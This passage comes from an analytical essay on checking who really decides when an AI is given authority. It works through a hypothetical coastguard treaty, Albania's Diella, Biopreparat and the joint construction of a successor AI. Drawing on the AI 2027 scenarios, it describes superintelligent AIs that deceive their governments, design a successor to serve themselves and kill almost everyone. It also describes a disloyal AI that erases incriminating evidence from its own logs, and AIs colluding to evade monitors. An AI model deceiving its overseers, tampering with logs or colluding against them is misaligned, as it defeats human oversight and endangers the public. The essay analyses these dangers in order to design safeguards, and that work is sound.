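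Economists have terms for the gap between Diella's title and its powers. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. If a manager signs whatever an expert puts in front of her, she has formal authority and the expert has real authority.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose one project from several. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so neither will pick one blindly. Each can put effort into finding out which projects are good. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, it picks its own favourite and gains *B*. If only the subordinate succeeds, it recommends its favourite, and the superior accepts because the alternative is to do nothing. The superior then gains α*B*,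 where α is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more closely their interests agree. Before the cost of the effort, the superior's expected gain is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The superior keeps formal authority, while the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose that an Albanian official examined 5 per cent of tenders closely (*E* = 0.05) and that a finished Diella produced a usable recommendation for 98 per cent (*e* = 0.98). Diella would then in effect decide 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93 per cent, of the tenders, even though the official signed every one. The Court's ruling settles who would be responsible for those decisions, but it would not ensure that the official read the files.

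The model also predicts which files the official would read. A small increase in *E* brings the superior a gain proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*, so the superior makes the most effort where the stakes are highest. If the cost of effort rises with the square of *E* and *e* stays the same, a decision with ten times the stakes is ten times as likely to get the superior's own judgement, up to a probability of 1.

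In the strait, the treaty would give M the formal authority. Aghion and Tirole assume that whoever holds the right to decide can enforce it, as an owner can dismiss a disobedient manager. But M cannot dismiss a captain, so its formal authority lasts only as long as B's officers respect it, and A needs to know whether they do.

### What makes a deployment a decoy

In a decoy deployment, the operator runs the inspected model unchanged and presents its outputs as the decisions, but conceals that the actions that matter would be the same whatever the outputs were.

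On the published evidence, Diella does not fit this definition of a decoy. The leader of the opposition's parliamentary group has called it a facade, but Albanian officials sign tenders openly, and the procurement agency admits that the system is unfinished. Diella would become a decoy if the government announced that Diella was choosing the winners while officials still chose them in private.

No check on weights, answers or chips can detect a decoy. Suppose the captains in one strait obey M, while those in another obey an admiral whose wishes have so far matched M's orders. The weights, radar reports, orders and signed statements from the chips could be identical in both straits, so a test that uses only these would give the same result. The difference appears when the admiral's wishes conflict with M's orders, and by then a ship may already have opened fire.

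An operator can also rely on a different system without meaning to deceive anyone. Leading laboratories hold back models stronger than the ones they sell because they are still testing them, cannot yet serve them cheaply, or consider them too dangerous to release. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. An inspector who had examined only the company's products would have missed that model. Likewise, B might offer M for inspection while its naval staff consult a better, undeclared model. A should ask which models the staff use as well as which one commands the ships.

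### Tests of who decides

The most direct test, which follows from the definition, is to change M's answer and see whether the action changes. Suppose M often has to choose which of two sectors to patrol first, and the choice hardly matters. On randomly selected days, a device that both states control could replace M's choice with a coin toss. Captains who were following someone else would match the coin about half the time, so they would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it on 20 days out of 20. The device could also withhold M's orders for an hour. The ships should then fall back on whatever the treaty prescribes, and if they keep manoeuvring together as before, somebody else is coordinating them.

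The device has to sit between M and every other system B controls, because if B's headquarters saw both the original and the altered order, it would know that it was being tested. The test also covers only orders that are safe to alter. A cannot, for example, replace an order to hold fire with an order to shoot. B could therefore obey M on every routine patrol and let the admiral decide in a confrontation. In procurement, altering a real ranking would cheat a real bidder, so an auditor would have to use invented tenders that officials cannot tell from genuine ones.

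A second approach is to prevent bypasses instead of looking for them. If the ships' guns and engines accepted only commands signed by the attested copy of M, B would have to alter equipment that A's inspectors can examine to bypass M. But the ships would still need manual controls, and B's navy has other ships that the treaty may not cover. B could also give M a false radar report and get back a genuine signed order to attack. A tender platform that rejected any award without Diella's signature would have the same weakness. An official could write the specification so that only one company met it, and Diella would then correctly choose that company. The commentator in Kosovo Online similarly worried that people could manipulate the system through the documents they enter.

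Counting overrides, the cases in which people reject the AI's answer, needs less equipment. The count can be very misleading, though. Suppose that a government awards 10,000 contracts in a year, worth €1 billion in all, and that officials overrule its AI in only 20:

| | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials followed the AI | 9,980 | €100 million | about €10,000 |
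| Officials overruled the AI | 20 | €900 million | €45 million |

The government could truthfully announce that the AI had made 99.8 per cent of the decisions, although officials had decided where 90 per cent of the money went. This could happen without a plot, because in Aghion and Tirole's model a superior uses their own judgement where the most is at stake. An auditor who checked 100 contracts at random would have an 18 per cent chance of finding an override. If the auditor instead drew contracts with probability proportional to their value, the chance would be 90 per cent with one contract and 99 per cent with two.

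Weighting by value works for contracts because they have prices. Nobody can say in advance what an order to hold fire is worth, so A would have to look at every override that involved force or the approach to a disputed line. B could also keep the count of overrides at zero by having its engineers adjust M's instructions until M gave the order the admiral wanted. Some overrides are proper. The Albanian Court requires human supervision of AI in public administration, and according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), it also wants institutions to be able to suspend a system whose data someone may have manipulated. A treaty that allowed B's officers to overrule M would have to specify when they could do so.

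A verifier can also compare the AI's workload with the decisions taken. If a ministry said that its AI had evaluated 5,000 tenders and the server's logs held 300 evaluations, the claim would be false. Diella's published figures count conversations and documents but no evaluations, which suggests that it is not evaluating tenders. In the strait, A can track B's ships on its own radar, an advantage that an auditor in Tirana lacks, and match each manoeuvre to a logged order and its time. A ship that turns ten minutes before M issues the order is following someone else. This check would catch B only if B were careless. A careful B would run M on every radar report, which takes little computing, and have its captains follow M's orders until B wanted them to do something else.

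A's inspectors could still interview captains and radio operators separately and ask each to describe the last time M's order differed from what headquarters wanted. Honest crews would have such stories, and coached crews might all tell the same story in the same words. But witnesses can be intimidated. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders, according to IntelliNews. If so, the people best placed to expose the rigging were in the most danger.

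### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union ran a much larger facade. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did make them, and much of what a visitor would have seen was genuine, but its institutes also developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons for the Soviet military. Ken Alibek, once its second-in-command, later said it had more than 30,000 staff.

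Western governments were suspicious early on. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory that did not belong to Biopreparat, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But the first senior insider to describe Biopreparat to the West was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989, about 16 years after its founding. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. They found aerosol test chambers, which made little sense for civilian research, and their hosts gave an innocent explanation for each. At one site a laboratory worker mentioned work on smallpox, which the authorities there were not supposed to have. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and the same year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the weapons programme had existed.

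A bypass of M would be easier to hide than Biopreparat, because it would need no factories and perhaps only an admiral, a few staff officers and the captains of the ships concerned. But the Soviet Union could stop most of its scientists from travelling, and neither side had agreed to let inspectors interview them. B would have agreed to such interviews. Biopreparat is a facade that was exposed, and nobody can count the ones that were not, so its 16 years are a poor guide to how long a typical facade lasts.

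### People judge the evidence

After each of these tests, a person still has to decide what the results mean. One critic of *AI 2040* raises this objection to the whole plan. Even if its instruments work perfectly, the critic argues, officials under pressure still have to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a secret project, and incentives that make cheating unprofitable don't stop people from reading ambiguous evidence the way they want to.

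The Soviet case supports the critic. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first found the Soviet explanation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak plausible, but later led the research showing that the anthrax had come through the air from the military site. After Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments had strong evidence of a breach and raised it with Moscow in private. They wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms to succeed and had other arms agreements to protect.

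The objection has less force for some checks than for others. A's leaders would struggle to explain away a hash that does not match, but honest experts may disagree about whether B's officers had a good reason to overrule M at night in bad weather. The treaty can make some of these disputed cases harder to explain away by fixing the consequences beforehand. For example, it could count any shot fired without a signed order from M as a breach, whatever the reason, and require B to hand over the ship's logs within 24 hours. This rule would sometimes condemn a captain who fired in self-defence, so the penalty for a first breach should be an inspection and not the end of the agreement.

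A's leaders might still ignore a breach if they had staked their reputations on the treaty. The inspectors should therefore send their findings to the government and, at the same time, to a committee that includes A's opposition parties.

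## Handing power to a jointly built AI: the treaty in AI 2027

Every check described so far starts with an AI that B built alone, which A then has to identify and watch. The two states could avoid much of that work by building a new AI, J, together and handing it both coastguards. Each state would watch the other throughout construction, so A would not have to work out whether the AI it inspected was the one B meant to use.

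### Building a successor instead of proving a program

The idea comes from discussions in the late 2000s about how two advanced AIs might come to trust each other. In *trade or merge?*, a post to the mailing list SL4, Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. They can trade, which involves bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each hides information from the other, or they can merge, which requires controlling managers who pursue their own interests. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

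Tim Freeman proposed a procedure for that proof, which Wei Dai discussed on the forum LessWrong. It lets one AI, X, show another, Y, that it runs a certain program:

1. X agrees to let a new machine replace it.
2. X and Y monitor the manufacturing together, and both see that the new machine runs the agreed program.
3. X shuts down and gives all its resources to the new machine.

Y can be confident only if X completes the last step. Otherwise X could build an honest machine, show it to Y and carry on as before. Dai noted that the same procedure produces a merger if Y also shuts down and gives its resources to the new machine. He called the technique "secure joint construction".

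A simple game shows why both sides might transfer their resources to J. Suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a side that defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. The two sides agree on a program for J and then decide separately whether to transfer. J cooperates if both transfer and defects if only one does. If B holds back, it faces a J that has A's resources and defects, so B gets at most 1 instead of 3. A risks nothing by transferring, because if B holds back, J defects just as A would have. The same method can enforce any agreement that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself alone.

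The game assumes that both sides can see whether a transfer has happened and that J follows its program. It also leaves out the bargaining. Suppose J can give a fishing ground to A (worth 10 to A and nothing to B), give it to B (worth 10 to B and nothing to A), or divide it, which is worth 7 to each because neither needs to patrol it. If J gives A's interests a weight *w* and B's a weight 1 − *w*, dividing the ground scores 7, giving it all to A scores 10*w*, and giving it all to B scores 10(1 − *w*), so J divides it only if *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.75, B would get nothing and should refuse to merge. Dai later preferred cooperative game theory, which looks for agreements that every party has a reason to join.

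The weights would also depend on each side's strength, which is partly secret. If B demanded a larger share because it would win a fight, A would ask for proof. That proof might be the range of a radar that A did not know about, and B would lose its advantage by revealing it.

### Consensus-1

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, rival AIs use this method on a world scale. The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The servers use a strengthened version of Nvidia's confidential computing, but the thieves get around the encryption by using an insider's administrator credentials to take control inside the protected area.

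In "Race", one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps using its most capable AI despite signs that it is working against its makers. By 2029 both countries depend on superintelligent AIs that secretly pursue their own goals. These AIs propose a treaty to end the arms race, under which a common successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 is supposed to promote the values of both nations, but the AIs design it to serve themselves, in proportion to the power each holds. Factories produce tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1, and these gradually replace the old chips and the systems running on them. The public in both countries celebrates, unaware that the AIs have deceived them and their governments. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

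In the "Slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect AI and builds a more trustworthy one. China's leaders are the most deceived in this ending, because the Chinese AI still has its own goals and secretly betrays them in return for a share of the resources in space. This treaty also relies on tamper-evident chips, which the two countries install at the same pace so that neither can gain by stopping halfway.

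The "Race" ending shows how the technique could work and still end in disaster, though a story cannot show that it would work. The chips run only Consensus-1, so there is no substitution, alteration or bypass. The mistake came earlier, when the governments let AIs they did not understand design the successor. Freeman's procedure protects the parties that watch the construction and understand what they see. In the "Race" ending, only the two AIs did both. For J, human experts from A and B would have to write the training program and choose the data themselves, rather than leave this to the AIs that J would replace.

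### A shared laboratory and a shared veto

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries build AI jointly without fully handing power to it. Goldstein and Salib argue that disarmament suits AI poorly because states would lose AI's civilian benefits, whereas sharing a model costs almost nothing. But if the two countries only promised to share their models, either could secretly develop a better one and share an inferior one. They would therefore merge two leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and have both governments direct their AI investment to the joint laboratory. It would train one base model and fine-tune it into an American version and a Chinese version. The countries would split the computing power for running the models about equally, since a model is of little use to a state that can run only 1/10,000 as many copies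 as its rival.

Goldstein and Salib respond to the risk of a secret project by arguing that the joint laboratory would be the best in the world, so a country using its models could be confident of being at the frontier. That makes a parallel system less useful but no easier to find. The researchers could also pass the joint laboratory's methods to a secret project, as could officials posted in each other's laboratories. Goldstein and Salib consider the spread of ideas between the countries an advantage, and it is one as long as neither country adds a secret improvement.

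The two fine-tuned versions are a further weakness if the models will hold power. Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code suggest that a short round of training on one subject can change a model's behaviour far beyond that subject. Unless China also inspected the fine-tuning, it would know which model the American version was built from, but not what that version would do in a crisis.

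The last stage of *AI 2040* is closer to a transfer of power. Around 2040, once people are very certain their AIs are trustworthy, they give the AIs the final say over what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make policy. If one of them attempted a coup and tried to launch missiles for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. The argument is that by then the main dangers would come from people who start wars or break agreements, such as the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years.

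This would not have to involve a single joint AI like Consensus-1. Countries could give their AIs different values, or let companies and individuals choose the values, and the AIs would settle conflicts by bargaining. Each country would then need to know that a trustworthy AI actually controlled its rival's missiles, which raises all the questions about M again. A jointly built AI with a veto in both countries would avoid some of those questions.

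### What joint construction settles

Building J together protects well against substitution at the start, because both states record the hash of J's weights as soon as training ends and neither has to trust a file from the other. They still need attestation or replay to show that J is the model running a month later. Chips that could run only J would help against both substitution and alteration, but the states would have to design and make the chips together too.

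Neither state can tell what J will do just from knowing which file is running. Marcellino objects in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* that an advanced AI's "source code" is likely to be a neural network, and that proving anything about its conduct may take too much computation. One reply there is that much more advanced AIs may not be built this way. The objection is strong for an AI built with present methods. AI Futures Project explains in *AI 2027* that a company can write down the rules it wants a model to follow and train it on them, but cannot check whether the model has adopted them. A and B could agree on every line of J's rules, watch every hour of training, and still be wrong about J's objectives.

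Whether a side can bypass J depends on whether it has handed over its resources. An exchange in *Proof of Collusion*, a discussion of how AIs could make binding commitments, describes the problem. An AI could build a second, cooperative AI, prove things about it, and then ignore it and act uncooperatively. The exchange suggests using secure hardware and audits of chip factories to prove that the AI making the promise is the one that was shown. But B's admiral is a person, and no chip can prove that he has stopped giving orders, so A needs J to control the resources he would use to act.

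### Keeping back 2 per cent

Suppose that A and B have equal forces and computing power, and that each promises to give J everything. B secretly keeps 2 per cent of its own assets, which would be as hard to find as a small reserve of hidden chips. Whether this matters depends on what B keeps:

| What B keeps | What J holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of its 50 patrol ships | 99 ships | B can cause an incident but cannot hold the strait |
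| 2 of its 100 units of computing power, with the same methods as J | 198 units | J has a 99-to-1 advantage |
| The same 2 units, with methods 1,000 times more efficient | 198 units | B has the equivalent of 2,000 units, a 10-to-1 advantage |
| 31 of its 1,550 nuclear warheads | 3,069 warheads | B can still destroy many cities |

The third row is based on a warning in *Trustworthy Computing* about a group of AI programs that police one another. If one program rewrote itself to use its computing power a thousand times more efficiently, the others might be unable to stop it even if they used most of their own resources. They could be sure of stopping it only if they controlled all the computing power it ran on, or something else it needed.

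In the example, B's reserve matches J once its methods are 99 times more efficient than J's. This could happen without a sudden discovery if the treaty froze J while methods elsewhere improved. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, the reserve would catch up in about 4.2 years, or in about two if it fell tenfold. Letting J improve as fast as the rest of the field would prevent this, but the two states would then have to keep approving updates.

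A small reserve matters when its value does not depend on its size, or when B needs it only once. A few warheads can deter an enemy, one copy of N can run on a handful of chips, and one ship can fire the first shot. A small reserve matters much less in a long contest decided by quantity, such as patrolling a whole coast, where B's single ship would soon need fuel and repairs.

A should therefore concentrate on the few assets that would let B act alone, such as missiles, command radios and manual controls. If J controlled the fuel depots and ammunition stores, B could keep a ship but not use it for long.

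### Who checks the builders

Each side's experts would look hard for anything in J that favoured the other side. But neither would have the same reason to look for a flaw that harmed both equally, and both might miss it because AI developers use similar methods and data. Adding AI inspectors may not solve the problem, because AIs that share goals could collude, as they do in the "Race" ending. In a 2026 variation on *AI 2027*, the US government orders two rival AIs to test each other. The disloyal AI, which is the more capable one, removes incriminating evidence from its own logs before the tests and casts doubt on the other, and the human experts cannot reach a firm conclusion.

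*AI 2040* would deal with this by not relying on trust until late in the process. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor each AI and refer anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also create some disloyal AIs under tight security, to learn how they behave and whether they could escape. These precautions would make undetected collusion less likely, but they would work only on AIs no more capable than the best human experts, and the plan would not use them to contain a superintelligence. A and B could also add reviewers for J from a country that depends on neither of them, who would have more reason to look for flaws that both had missed.

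### Who goes first

One objection to Dai's idea was that someone has to hand over their resources first, and the other can then keep its own. Dai replied that J's program could be conditional, as in the game. If B failed to transfer its resources, J would act exactly as A would have acted. A would then lose little by going first, provided that A had checked this part of J's program.

Moving the ships gradually also helps. Suppose A and B each have 50 ships and transfer them to J in pairs, one from each side. After *k* pairs, J has 2*k* ships and each state has 50 − *k*. If B then breaks the agreement, J acts for A, so B's 50 − *k* ships face 50 + *k*. B would have 40 ships against 60 after ten pairs, and 10 against 90 after 40 pairs. B's best moment to break the agreement is therefore at the beginning, when it has given up the fewest ships.

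The calculation assumes that the ships B has transferred obey J. If their captains are still loyal to the admiral, B can take all 50 back at any point. Before releasing its next ship, A should check that the last one B transferred follows J, using the same tests it would use on M's captains. Some powers, such as the legal right to command the coastguard, are hard to divide into 50 parts. Both states could sign those over in one document that takes effect only when J has received all the ships.

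### A handover that nobody can reverse

The arrangement is binding because neither side can take its resources back, which also means neither can correct a mistake. Any power to undo the handover works like a hidden reserve. If A alone could switch J off, it could do so just before attacking. If switching J off required both states, B could refuse while J was making errors in B's favour.

According to *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, an AI that people can shut down or change seemingly could not merge with one that they cannot, or with one that answers to different people. Before building J, A and B would therefore have to agree on who could stop it. *AI 2040* has no way to undo a mistaken handover either. It relies on waiting until people are very certain, and Astral Codex Ten would accept delaying the later step to superintelligence until 2100 if the AIs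 needed that long.

A coastguard treaty could be less ambitious. The two states could hand over the ships for a fixed term of perhaps two years, then get them back in pairs unless both agreed to renew the treaty. Returning the ships would reverse the earlier calculation, so the temptation to cheat would grow as J's fleet shrank. Or the states could keep command of their ships and give J only a veto, so that the guns on both sides would fire only with J's signature. B would still need to prove that it had no unmodified guns, but a flaw in J would do less damage, because J might leave a ship unable to defend itself but could not order an attack.
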